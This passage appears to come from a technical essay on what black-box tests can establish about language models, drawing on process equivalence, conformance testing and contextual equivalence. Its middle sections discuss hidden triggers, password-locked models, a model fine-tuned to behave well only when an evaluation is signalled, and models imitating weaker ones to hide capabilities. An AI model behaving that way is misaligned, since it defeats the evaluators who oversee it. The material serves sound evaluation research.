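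All this assumes exact equality. Small differences between two models at each token can add up over a run. Suppose U has a 1% chance of writing a certain word at each step and R has practically none. A test of one token will rarely distinguish them, but over 500 tokens the word will appear in about 99% of U's answers. The tolerance ε must therefore apply to whole runs rather than to single tokens.

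### Text, probabilities and restarts

Testers have different kinds of access, and the usual practices correspond to the process notions as follows.

| What the tester does | What it yields | Corresponding notion |
|---|---|---|
| Asks each benchmark question once | A sample of traces | Trace equivalence, in part |
| Allows several attempts and counts any success | A successful run, or none so far | May testing |
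| Reports that every attempt met a refusal | No counterexample so far | Must testing |
| Compares success rates with the oracle model's | Estimates of success probabilities | Probabilistic testing |
| Reads the next-token probabilities | The odds of each next move from one state | One step of probabilistic bisimulation |
| Resumes the same conversation several times | Several continuations of one state | Copying the machine |

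Better access to a frozen model makes differences easier to find but doesn't create new ones. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used only sampled text to test whether companies selling access to Meta's Llama models were serving the weights Meta had published. They measured the distance between a sample of each service's completions and a sample from the published weights. With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt, their best test detected a typical alteration, such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services.

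Gao and colleagues' choice of measure works like a choice of observer. A measure that records only whether each answer is correct can't distinguish two models that are equally accurate but write differently. A measure that checks whether two whole completions are identical can in principle find any difference, but long completions in a small sample may never match. Gao and colleagues got their best results by comparing completions token by token, although this measure can't separate every pair of distributions. They also found that fine-tuning a model on computer code visibly changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. An observer may thus learn that somebody has altered a model without learning which capabilities it has.

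Token probabilities are far more informative. Chauvin and colleagues sent the one-letter prompt "x" and compared the probabilities of the reply's first token. Across 290 altered versions of five small models, their statistic ranked an altered model above an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, against 67% for the text-based test of Gao and colleagues. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year instead of $146. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These services would not show the probability of 1081 if it ranked fiftieth.

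Choosing inputs cleverly can make up for much of this. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts where the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probability. They sent each of many short inputs three times at the lowest temperature and kept those that produced more than one answer. On these prompts, even a tiny change in the weights can make the model give the same answer every time, so the change can be detected from the text alone. This worked about as well as reading the probabilities. The method is good at detecting a change at some convenient input, but it doesn't help find the particular input that unlocks a capability.

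Being able to restart from any point doesn't change which frozen models are equivalent, but it can make rare successes much easier to find. Suppose an exploit takes two steps and the model gets each right once in a thousand times. A tester who starts afresh each time would need about a million attempts. A tester who can recognise a correct first step and restart from it would need about two thousand, a thousand for each step.

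### Where hidden state comes back

The argument so far assumes that the visible text is the whole state, and many commercial systems break this assumption.

Hidden reasoning is the clearest case of two conversations having the same visible text but different states. Before answering, reasoning models write out working that the user doesn't see. If the system keeps this working for later turns, the model may have already worked out 23 × 47 by repeated addition in one conversation but not in the other.

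A guessing game shows what an observer can and can't learn about such a system. In Bulls-and-Cows, a host picks a secret five-digit number and scores each guess by how many digits are right. Kocakir and Ugurdag compared a host that picks a number at the start with one that never picks. The second host scores each guess against a number drawn at random from those that fit all its earlier answers. Both hosts produce the same distribution of transcripts, and simulated games against either lasted 5.92 guesses on average. The first host corresponds to abc+abd, where the first step settles the ending, and the second to a(bc+bd), where the ending stays open for longer. An observer can't tell the hosts apart by playing complete games, but can by copying a game halfway through and finishing each copy, because copies of the first host all have the same number while copies of the second may end with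 different ones.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on language models in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. After four turns of Hangman, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked the model for its secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. Four models passed between 2% and 12% of the time when they had only the visible conversation, and between 82% and 98% of the time when they kept their hidden reasoning. In this case, copying the machine reveals something that single conversations can't.

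Keeping the reasoning is now common. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, its newer models keep it between turns by default, while many older ones strip it out. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", but lets developers send encrypted reasoning back with the next request or continue from a stored response. A tester can therefore branch a real conversation, but can't always start from one they wrote themselves. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service for some models rejects a request if the text before the hidden reasoning has been edited. The tester can drop the reasoning and carry on, but is then testing a different state. A developer who can read the hidden text doesn't have this problem, because the visible and hidden text together determine the state.

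Memory across conversations causes a similar problem. Some products store facts about the user and use them in later chats, so a new chat isn't the fresh start that process theory assumes. Mahran's theory also excludes anything carried over from one test to the next. A tester would have to clear the memory each time or treat its contents as part of the input.

Routing between models is harmless if the rule depends only on the visible text, because the models and the rule together are then a single function of the text. Fable 5 would meet this condition if its classifiers always sent the same cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A rule that depends on server load or the customer's account brings back the hidden branches of ab+ac, as does a random choice of model that lasts for the whole conversation. A dishonest provider could exploit this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity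 Test (2025)* considers providers who swap in another model at random, or who recognise suspicious-looking test prompts and send them elsewhere. According to *API-TAIL (2026)*, studies of commercial services have found both false claims about which model is running and routing that customers can't see.

Finally, a model may change after it is tested, and the results then describe a system that customers no longer use. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. No provider confirmed any of them, and two said that they couldn't share details. Some changes are accidental. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks.

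Even with fixed weights, the probabilities vary slightly because a server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests affects the rounding. An outside evaluator therefore can't check for exact equality, but allowing a small tolerance usually solves the problem.

### Where the system begins and ends

Whether a system has hidden state depends partly on what counts as part of the system. Mahran describes two natural choices. If the system is the bare model, prompts, scaffolds and tool results are inputs, and fine-tuning produces a different system. If the system is the whole deployed product, it also includes the prompt template, scaffold, tools and sampler, and changing any of these produces a different system.

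A scaffold might keep notes in a file and paste them into each prompt. To a customer who never sees the file, the product has memory and can respond differently to the same message on different days. An engineer who watches the model's input can see that the notes are ordinary text and that the model is as deterministic as before. A search engine has the same effect. Its results change from day to day, which makes the product unpredictable from outside, but the bare model receives them as more input.

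The result of a black-box evaluation also depends on the sampler. If the sampler excludes tokens with a probability below one in a hundred, the product can never answer 1081, even though the weights still give that token a probability of one in a thousand.

A claim about the bare model covers every text that any scaffold might assemble, so it is much harder to support. A claim about the product is easier to test because customers control only part of the text that reaches the model, but it no longer applies once the developer changes the scaffold or adds a tool. Outside testers usually have access only to the product, so their results are evidence about the product on the day they tested it. To get evidence about the model, they need the developer to tell them what else was running or let them send text to the model directly.

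## How much do finitely many passed tests establish?

Testers can send a model only a tiny fraction of the prompts it could receive. What they can conclude about the rest depends on how they chose the prompts and what they assume about the model.

In the simplest case, testers draw prompts at random from a large pool and count a test as a hit if the model shows the capability. Let q be the probability of a hit, averaged over the pool and over the randomness in sampling the model's outputs. The probability that m independent tests all miss is (1 − q)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−qm). If testers accept a probability η that every test misses, they need about ln(1/η)/q tests. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, η is 0.05 and they need about 3/q tests.

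| Hit rate q | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

At one test per second, three billion tests would take 95 years.

The same formula works in reverse. If the unlearned model U gets none of 500 multiplication problems right, testers can rule out hit rates above about 3/500, or 0.6%, in the sense that a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one hit. The probability that the rate is below 0.6% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible the different rates were beforehand. A service with a million such requests a day could still give up to 6,000 correct answers daily without contradicting the result.

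Comparing U with the oracle model R takes more tests if R sometimes succeeds too. On multiple-choice questions with four options, both models get about 25% right by guessing. If each model answers m questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75/m). This is half a percentage point at m = 15,000, and with fewer questions a real difference of one point is hard to tell from luck.

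These figures also hold only if the tests are independent. If 500 questions share one template and the model misreads it, the testers have in effect run a single test.

Estimating how likely each query is to produce an unwanted behaviour gives more information than recording only whether it did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated these probabilities for behaviours such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest probability grew predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast rare failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Such a forecast only extrapolates to more queries of the kind already tried. It would fail for a password-locked model, because queries without the password provide no information about what the model does when given it.

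### When real inputs differ from test inputs

The hit rate q depends on both the model and the pool of prompts, so the same model can have a very different hit rate in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that was seldom tested in snow but is used where it snows on nearly every trip.

Srivastava's first theorem concerns testers who draw their inputs at random. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that contains a hidden trigger, which is some yes-or-no property of the input that the model detects internally. The two models give identical outputs on every input without the trigger and completely different outputs on inputs with it. Let q be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share in real use, and L the difference in average harm between the two kinds of input, on a scale from 0 to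 1. An evaluator sees the answers to m test inputs and has to estimate the average harm in use. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models the expected error is no smaller than

(δL/4)(1 − q)ᵐ.

The proof has three steps. The two models' average harm in use differs by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. The probability that no trigger comes up in testing is at least (1 − q)ᵐ, and in that case the evaluator sees the same thing whichever model is being tested. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, the evaluator then picks the wrong side half the time. Multiplying δL/2, (1 − q)ᵐ and 1/2 gives the bound.

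Suppose that U can still multiply when the question is in Korean, and that Korean makes up one in 10,000 test prompts but 10% of real prompts. Take L = 1 and count a correct product as the harm. The true average is then 0% for the safe model and 10% for U. The lower bound on the error is 2.3 percentage points after 1,000 tests and 0.12 after 30,000. If the tests contain no Korean, q is zero and the bound stays at 2.5 points however many tests there are. That bound understates the worst-case error, because an evaluator who has learned nothing can do no better than guess 5%, which is off by five points for either model.

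More tests therefore help only if they sometimes include the inputs that matter. Let K be the largest factor by which any input is more common in use than in the tests. The hit rate in use is then at most K times the hit rate in the tests, so it takes about 3K/r tests to show with 95% confidence that the rate in use is below r. For a customer who writes only in Korean, K is at least 10,000 in this example, and showing a rate below one in a thousand would take at least 30 million tests. If the testers write half their prompts in Korean, and these otherwise resemble the customer's, K falls to 2 and 6,000 tests are enough. If some inputs occur in use but never in the tests, K is infinite and no number of tests is enough.

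Attackers make the difference as large as possible, because they look for the rare prompt that works and then use it every time. Once someone publishes that prompt, the hit rate in use can jump from almost zero to the share of users who want the capability, even though the model and its test results haven't changed.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a similar argument about whether a model is aligned, meaning that it follows its intended aims in all situations. In one example, an agent must cross a grid that contains lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half the layouts in use do. An agent that cuts through the lava whenever the rails are missing passes every test, and another 10,000 layouts with rails would reveal nothing more. He calls this problem normative indistinguishability. His theorem shows that finite tests can't distinguish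 between two hypotheses about a model that predict the same behaviour on every test but different behaviour elsewhere. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, so the argument depends mainly on showing that real models can behave this way. To show this, he fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit.

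He also shows that the probability of any kind of action can differ between tests and use by at most √(2I), where I is the information that the model's observations carry about whether it is being tested or used, measured in nats (a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms). If the model can always tell which is happening, I is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the formula gives no useful limit. If I is 0.005, the difference is at most ten percentage points. For a frozen language model, the observations are the text, so testers can reduce the possible difference by making their prompts resemble real ones, but not by adding more prompts of the same kind.

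### Testers who choose their questions

Skilled testers follow up on odd answers and try inputs that no ordinary user would type, rather than sampling at random. Srivastava's second theorem covers testers who can send any input and choose each one based on all the previous answers.

In the proof, no strategy helps the tester find the trigger. A randomly drawn function assigns each possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below q form the trigger set. The function comes from a family in which the numbers for any m different inputs are independent, so the tester learns nothing from misses about where to look next. Each new query hits the trigger set with probability q, and m queries find it with probability at most mq. Srivastava derives from this that the expected error is at least (qL/4)(1 − mq).

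This bound has q where the bound for random testers has δ. The construction scatters the trigger evenly over all inputs, so on average it is as rare in use as in the tests. With q at one in 10,000 and 1,000 queries, the guaranteed error is about 0.002 percentage points. That is negligible as an average, but a billion requests would include about 100,000 triggers, which could matter for a harm that only has to happen once. Cryptographic results go further and show, under standard but unproven assumptions, that a model can contain hidden behaviour that no tester with realistic computing power can find by querying it.

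Srivastava points out that these are worst cases and don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. The theorems also assume that the trigger has no effect on other inputs, but in a real model it might. If U did slightly better on problems written partly in Korean, a tester could notice and try more Korean. If the trigger were scattered randomly, the tester would have no such clues. How much better clever testers do than random ones therefore depends on whether the capability partly shows on nearby inputs, and passed tests alone don't settle that.

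### Models that imitate weaker ones

The unsafe models in these theorems behave like safe ones except when triggered. Mahran studies the more general case of a model that gives the answers of a weaker one. The model and its evaluator each have a partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups so that every input belongs to exactly one. Neither can tell apart inputs that are in the same group of its own partition. Partition A is at least as fine as partition B if every group in A lies inside a single group in B.

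Mahran illustrates this with twenty worked solutions to a problem. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge who reads only the final answer has ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. The judge sends a solution to a model and accepts any reply with the same final answer, a procedure that Mahran calls the echo test. Three models take it:

- One reads both the reasoning and the answer, and always replies with a valid solution that has the right answer. It passes all twenty times.
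- One reads only the answer and gives exactly the same replies, so it passes too.
- One reads only the answer and mistakes 8 for 3. It has to give the same reply to both, so it fails on at least one of them.

Under Mahran's one-sided bound, passing shows that a model distinguishes at least as much as the judge, but not that it distinguishes no more. The judge can catch a model that misses a distinction the judge draws, provided the test includes the right pair of inputs. But the judge can't tell whether the model draws additional distinctions, because the model can always ignore them.

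Adding a second judge who reads the reasoning helps only if the model cooperates. A model that reads the reasoning can then prove that it does, but if it keeps replying "valid" to everything, it fails the same tests as a model that can't read the reasoning. A detector that treated failures as signs of concealment would flag models that really are weak, and it would never flag a model that appears only as capable as the judge.

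The result on exact imitation follows from the same idea. If model B's partition is at least as fine as model C's, B's view of an input determines which of C's groups the input is in, so B can reply as C would. If it does, B and C give the same reply to every input, and no judge can tell them apart, even with harder questions or a longer conversation.

Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behavioural tests alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperative, meaning roughly that it passes every test it is able to pass. This bears on the safety cases that developers write. Training can make a model uncooperative even if the model has no motives. For example, a developer who trains U to give R's answers on the forget set is training it to imitate a weaker model. If U matches R only on prompts like those in the training set, it will fail tests that it could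 have passed under some other prompt.

The theory rests on assumptions that fit language models to different degrees. One of them, that nothing carries over between tests, is false for products with memory. Memory wouldn't help an evaluator detect an exact imitation, because its replies would still be identical, but it would weaken the guarantee of catching a weaker model. The model that mistakes 8 for 3 could answer 3 the first time and 8 the second, and pass by luck. Random replies also weaken the guarantee, but Mahran shows that repeating the tests addresses this. A model whose replies vary randomly passes on both members of a confused pair with probability at most one quarter. If the judge sends each member ten times, the probability of passing every time is below one in a million.

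A stronger assumption is that a model can turn what it perceives into any reply. To imitate R exactly, U would have to reproduce R's particular mistakes, such as answering 70 to 23 × 47, with the right frequencies on every possible text. A network with finite training will probably slip somewhere. Mahran treats the prompts that recover abilities from password-locked models as slips of this kind. To recognise a slip, testers need to know how a weak model would have answered, which they can check if they have R. For a large commercial model without an oracle, an odd answer shows only that the model isn't quite the weak model they imagined, and genuinely weak models also differ from one another. The theorem proves that perfect imitation is possible in principle, but experiments are needed to show how closely trained models approach it.

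The half of the theory that detects weaker models is also of little use for language models. A model that can repeat its prompt word for word distinguishes all prompts, so it passes any echo test. It may copy "23 × 47" perfectly without being able to multiply. Mahran accepts this and claims only that drawing a distinction is necessary for a capability that depends on it.

### Test suites that settle the question

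In software testing, a finite set of tests can sometimes prove that a black box behaves correctly on infinitely many inputs, but the proof always needs an assumption about the box. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that if the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine could pass every test by behaving correctly for N inputs and then go wrong on the next one. Testers therefore state which machines they consider possible, a set called the fault domain. A test suite is complete for a fault domain if every machine in it that passes all the tests is equivalent to the specification. An assumption that allows a general conclusion from finitely many passes is called a test hypothesis.

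The best-known hypothesis, which goes back to Edward Moore in 1956, is that the machine has at most a given number of states. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) turned this into a practical procedure now called the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii had found independently. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a machine that reads a string of a's and b's and accepts it if the second-to-last letter is an a.

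This machine has four states, which it reaches after the empty string, a, ab and aa. To tell them apart, testers note whether the machine accepts the string as it stands, and whether it accepts the string with one more a at the end:

| String so far | As it stands | With another a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | reject | reject |
| a | reject | accept |
| ab | accept | reject |
| aa | accept | accept |

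Suppose testers receive a black box that is meant to work like this, and they know it has at most four states. They test it in two stages, restarting it before each test.

1. They run the eight tests in the table. If the results are right, the box has shown four different patterns, so it must have been in four different states. These are all the states it has.
2. From each of the four states they send one further letter, a or b, and then check the pattern again. The pattern identifies the state to which that letter leads.

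The testers now know every state and transition, so they know how the box responds to any string. This takes 14 distinct strings, none longer than four letters.

If the box may have up to k more states than the specification, testers have to insert every string of up to k + 1 input symbols before checking the pattern. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows in proportion to n²sᵏ⁺¹, where n is the number of states in the specification and s is the number of input symbols. If the machine above may have up to 20 extra states, n²sᵏ⁺¹ is about 34 million.

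Moore's example of a combination lock shows why the number grows so fast. The machine behaves normally until it receives one particular sequence. A combination of 20 letters, each a or b, adds only about 20 states, but testers may have to try all 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, to find it. A password-locked model is the same kind of machine, but its passwords are built from many thousands of tokens instead of two letters.

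Simpler ways of testing a machine give weaker guarantees. Chow showed that tests that together use every transition at least once will catch wrong outputs but can miss a transition to the wrong state, because that mistake shows only in what the machine does later. A benchmark that covers every topic once has a similar weakness.

### Is there a comparable assumption for a neural network?

Chow relied on human judgement to set the limit on the number of states. This was easier than it would be for a black box, because he was checking a design that engineers could read. The limit applied to the correct version of that design, and they could estimate its number of states from the draft. He applied the method by hand to three real systems, including one for telephone switching. For a black box, Vaandrager and Melse see no sensible way to justify a small limit, since each additional yes-or-no variable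 in a program can double the number of states.

A frozen language model has a finite number of states. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes such a model's text generation as a finite-state Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) puts the number of states at about Tᴷ for a model that has a vocabulary of T tokens and reads at most K tokens at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a window of 100,000, that is about 10^450,000 states. A complete test suite for machines of this size exists in theory, but running it would be no easier than trying every text.

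Many texts probably leave the model in equivalent states, so the number that need testing could be far smaller. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* observes that only a few words can sensibly follow a given text. But even with ten candidates at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sensible texts of 100 tokens, and a password needn't be sensible. To justify testing fewer texts in a proof, testers would have to show that the model behaves the same way on the texts they left out as on those they tried, which the tests were supposed to establish.

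Vaandrager and Melse make a more flexible assumption, that every state of the black box can be reached in at most k inputs from some situation on a chosen list, such as a list with one situation for each state of the specification. The number of extra states this allows grows exponentially with k. They prove that several standard test suites, including those of the W-method, are also complete under this assumption. The assumption rules out long combination locks but allows many other faults.

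For a language model, the hypothesis would be that every prompt leaves the model in a state equivalent to one it can reach by adding at most k tokens to a listed prompt. Even with k = 3, each listed prompt has 33 trillion continuations. Nothing in how neural networks compute guarantees that the hypothesis holds. A question in Korean needn't be equivalent to any short extension of a question in English, and a password of ten tokens would violate the hypothesis.

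Randomness is a lesser obstacle. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to nondeterministic automata and to weighted automata, whose transitions carry numbers. If a model samples its answers, testers would have to repeat each test to estimate probabilities. This would require many more test runs, but the principle would be the same.

A finite bound is much easier to defend for a product that restricts its inputs. Suppose customers can only type two two-digit numbers into a form, and the software inserts them into a fixed prompt. The model can then receive only 8,100 different prompts, and testers can try them all. The software around a model may also be small enough to check in full. In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) exhaustively explore a declared finite model of a security system up to a set limit, while allowing the language model inside it to behave in any way. This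 check needs no assumptions about what the language model can do, but it shows only which actions the declared system permits.

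## When can one component replace another inside any larger program?

Programmers often want to replace one part of a large program without changing any result. Comparing the old and new parts on their own may not settle whether this is safe, because the rest of the program may use them in ways nobody tried. In 1968 James Morris proposed a definition of program equivalence that covers every possible use. He devised it for the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function. Accattoli, Lancelot and colleagues (2024) describe it as the de facto standard.

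### Contextual equivalence

A context, written C[·], is a program with a hole in it, and C[M] is the complete program made by putting component M into the hole. Components M and N are contextually equivalent if C[M] and C[N] give the same observable result for every context the language allows.

In *Operationally-Based Theories of Program Equivalence*, Pitts notes that whether one component can replace another depends on how programs run and which results count as observable. For the lambda calculus, the usual observation is whether the program halts. For PCF, a small language of functions on numbers and truth values, Gordon Plotkin observed the final value. In the notation used earlier for the unlearned model U and the oracle model R, O shrinks to a single observer who reads the result, and C grows to include every program in the language.

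A stack is a simple example. It stores items and returns the most recently added one first. Version L keeps its items in a list, newest first. Version A keeps them in an array, with a counter for how many there are. To add an item, it writes to the next slot and raises the counter. To remove one, it returns the last item and lowers the counter. If the stack is empty, both versions return 0. Here is one context, with the stack's code as the hole:

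```
s = new_stack()
push(s, 3)
push(s, 5)
print(10 * pop(s) + pop(s))
```

The program prints 53 with either version of the stack. Version A never erases anything, so its array still contains 3 and 5 afterwards. In a language that hides the inside of the stack, no program can read these leftover values, so the two versions are equivalent. In C, they are not equivalent, because a program can read the memory directly.

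One context is enough to show that two components differ. Pitts distinguishes the lists [0, 1] and [0] with a program that reads the second item, which returns 1 for [0, 1] and nothing for [0].

In the language Pitts studies, observing a program's final value, observing only whether that value is 42, and observing only whether the program returns a number all give the same equivalence, because contexts can convert one difference into another. If C[M] returns 7 and C[N] returns 8, then "if C[·] = 7 then 42 else 0" returns 42 only with M. If an endless loop replaces the 0, the program returns a number only with M.

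If observers measure running time by counting every step, 2 + 2 and 4 are no longer equivalent, because 2 + 2 takes one more step. Accattoli and colleagues propose counting only the steps in which the component and its context interact, and they prove that the resulting equivalence again ignores purely internal computation.

### When equivalent parts make different wholes

An equivalence is a congruence if equivalent components remain equivalent when placed in the same context. Contextual equivalence always has this property, because if some context D separated C[M] from C[N], then the context D[C[·]] would separate M from N.

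An equivalence based on watching components in isolation may not be a congruence. The vending machines a(b+c) and ab+ac, for example, have the same completed traces. Now connect each to a customer who inserts a coin and accepts only coffee, which is the process ab. Van Glabbeek models such connections with an operator ∩ that lets an action happen only if both sides can perform it. The results are

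a(b+c) ∩ ab = ab and (ab+ac) ∩ ab = ab + a.

The second combination can take the coin and then get stuck, so it has the completed trace a, which the first lacks. Completed-trace equivalence is therefore not a congruence for ∩. Finding no difference between the two machines when observing them separately does not make it safe to swap them inside a larger program.

A general way to repair such an equivalence is to count p and q as equivalent only if C[p] and C[q] are equivalent in the old sense for every context C built from the chosen operators. This gives the coarsest congruence contained in the original equivalence. Van Glabbeek proves that for completed traces and ∩, this congruence is failures equivalence. The context that separates two processes differing on a failure pair ⟨σ, X⟩ is much like the test used earlier for that pair, but an ordinary component replaces the switches of the failures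 machine. The component performs σ and then offers only the actions in X.

### Richer contexts

A language with more operators has more contexts, and these may separate more processes. Consider sequencing, where p;q runs p until it can do nothing more and then runs q. The processes

a + ab + a(b+c) and a + a(b+c)

have the same failure pairs, because in both of them a may lead to a dead stop, which refuses everything. Now run each one followed by c. In the second process, c is always possible after a, either because the process has stopped and c comes next or because b+c offers it. In the first, a may lead to the state b, which has not stopped and does not offer c. A customer who insists on c can therefore get stuck with the first process but not with the second.

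A context can also copy the machine, as an observer might. Bloom and colleagues define an operator that lets a process take one step and then runs two copies of the result side by side. The operator can produce the completed trace abcbd from a(bc+bd) but not from abc+abd.

Bloom and colleagues asked how far this could go with reasonable operators, which they took to be those defined by rules in a format called GSOS. The premises of a GSOS rule may state which actions the operator's arguments can and cannot perform next. The conclusion gives an action for the combined process and what that process then becomes, which may include several copies of an argument. For example, sequencing fits the format with rules such as "if p can do nothing and q can do b, then p;q can do b". Almost all the operators that researchers had proposed for process languages up to then also fit it.

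Two processes have the same completed traces in every GSOS context if and only if they are ready similar. Ready similar means that each can simulate the other, matching it move by move while always having the same set of actions available. One half of the proof works because GSOS rules depend only on which actions are possible next, so a process that matches another in this way triggers the same rules.

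For the other half, Bloom and colleagues turn each logical formula that distinguishes two processes into a context. The context emits t whenever the process performs a required action and f if it performs a forbidden one, and it copies the process wherever the formula contains "and". For example, the formula ⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩⟨c⟩ ∧ ⟨b⟩⟨d⟩) requires five actions. Its context can emit t five times with a(bc+bd) but at most four times with abc+abd, because abc+abd is copied after a has already determined whether it ends in c or d, so both copies have the same ending.

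No GSOS context separates a(bc+bd) from a(bc+bd)+abc, although they are not bisimilar. One could add an operator that signals whenever its two arguments are not bisimilar, but Bloom and colleagues object that this begs the question, and they knew of nobody who wanted such an operator in a programming language. They also exclude operators that inspect how a program is written. An operator that acts only when its argument is written as 0 would separate 0 from 0+0, although both programs do nothing. Fine-tuning resembles such an operator because it works on a model's weights and not only on its behaviour.

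### How to prove something about every context

Proving that two components are equivalent means covering infinitely many contexts. The natural approach is induction, from small contexts to larger ones. Pitts explains that it is hard to find an assumption strong enough to prove every step, because a program that returns a number may use functions and lists while computing it.

Robin Milner's context lemma of 1977 removes most of the contexts for PCF. If M and N are functions of n arguments, they are contextually equivalent if and only if, for all arguments A₁, …, Aₙ and every value v,

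M A₁…Aₙ returns v exactly when N A₁…Aₙ returns v.

Suppose M doubles a number by computing x + x and N by computing 2 × x. Both return 2k if the argument evaluates to k, and neither returns anything if evaluating the argument never ends. By the lemma, no program gives a different result when N replaces M, even if it passes the function to other functions or calls it a thousand times. *Full Abstraction and the Context Lemma* (Jim and Meyer, 1991) extended the result to every language whose evaluation rules have a certain form modelled on PCF's.

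The lemma can fail when components have memory. Let M return 0 on its first call and 1 on every later call, and let N always return 0. The first call returns 0 with either component, but the second returns 1 with M and 0 with N, so a program that makes two calls can behave differently depending on which component it uses.

Infinite lists need another method, because removing the first item of a list leaves another list that is no simpler. Pitts uses a form of bisimulation and proves that it coincides with contextual equivalence for his language. In one example, iterate f x stands for the list x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on, while map f applies f to every item. Compare

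map f (iterate f x) and iterate f (f x).

The lists `map f (iterate f x)` and `iterate f (f x)` both begin with `f x`. Their tails are `map f (iterate f (f x))` and `iterate f (f (f x))`, which are the same pair with `f x` in place of `x`. The relation containing all such pairs is therefore a bisimulation, so the lists are equivalent.

*An Introduction to Logical Relations* (Skorstengaard, 2019) presents the method of logical relations. The name comes from a memorandum Plotkin wrote in 1973, and William Tait used a method in the same spirit in 1967. A logical relation specifies, for each type of data, when two components are related. Two numbers are related if they are equal, and two functions are related if they turn related arguments into related results. The proof shows that each construct of the language preserves the relation. For function application, if f is related to f′ and x to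 x′, then f(x) is related to f′(x′) by the definition of related functions. Once this has been shown for every construct, it follows that any program with related components in its hole gives related results, and if the results are numbers they must be equal.

To apply this to the stacks, we choose a relation between their hidden data. A list of n items is related to an array with a counter if the counter is n and the first n slots hold the same items in reverse order. The other slots can contain anything. Pushing v puts it at the front of the list and in slot n + 1 of the array, so the two are still related. Popping returns the same item from both. The item stays in the array, but in a slot beyond the counter, which the relation ignores. If a program can handle stacks only through these operations, it gets the same answers from both versions. The argument fails if the program can read the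 array directly, because reading a slot doesn't preserve the relation.

### Full abstraction

One can compare components by assigning each a mathematical object as its meaning, instead of reasoning about contexts. In Jim and Meyer's terms, such a model is adequate if components with the same meaning are always contextually equivalent. It is fully abstract if contextually equivalent components also always have the same meaning. A fully abstract model therefore reduces the question of whether two components are interchangeable in every possible context to whether their meanings are equal.

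Adequate models are much easier to find. The standard model of PCF contains a function called parallel-or, which returns "true" if either of its two arguments is true, even if computing the other never ends. No PCF program can compute it, because PCF has to evaluate one argument before the other and may get stuck there. Let T₀ and T₁ be programs that take a function p and make three checks:

- p(true, loop) is true, where loop is a computation that never ends.
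- p(loop, true) is true.
- p(false, false) is false.

If all three succeed, T₀ returns 0 and T₁ returns 1. Otherwise both run forever. Every p written in PCF fails at least one check, so neither program returns anything, and they are equivalent by the context lemma. In the model, parallel-or passes all three checks, so T₀ and T₁ have different meanings.

Adding parallel-or to the language makes the model fully abstract, as Plotkin and Vladimir Sazonov showed. T₀ and T₁ are then no longer equivalent, although neither program has changed. Any proof that two components are interchangeable depends on which contexts the language can express, so a new language feature can invalidate it.

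The alternative is to keep the language unchanged and find a better model. Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Malacaria considered earlier models of PCF unsatisfactory because they contained "junk". They contrasted these models with Milner's result, which ties full abstraction to whether programs can define the model's basic elements. According to *Game Semantics*, models that treat computation as a game between a program and its environment gave the first descriptions of PCF's fully abstract model that did not rely on the language's syntax.

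Full abstraction has a related meaning for compilers, which translate programs into a lower-level language such as machine code. A compiler is fully abstract if two programs are equivalent in the original language exactly when their translations are equivalent in the lower-level one. The requirement that matters for security is that equivalent programs stay equivalent after translation. An ordinary compiler wouldn't keep the two stacks equivalent, because machine code linked with version A could read the values left over in the array, including any passwords. With a fully abstract compiler, hostile machine code can learn no more about a program than code in the original language could.

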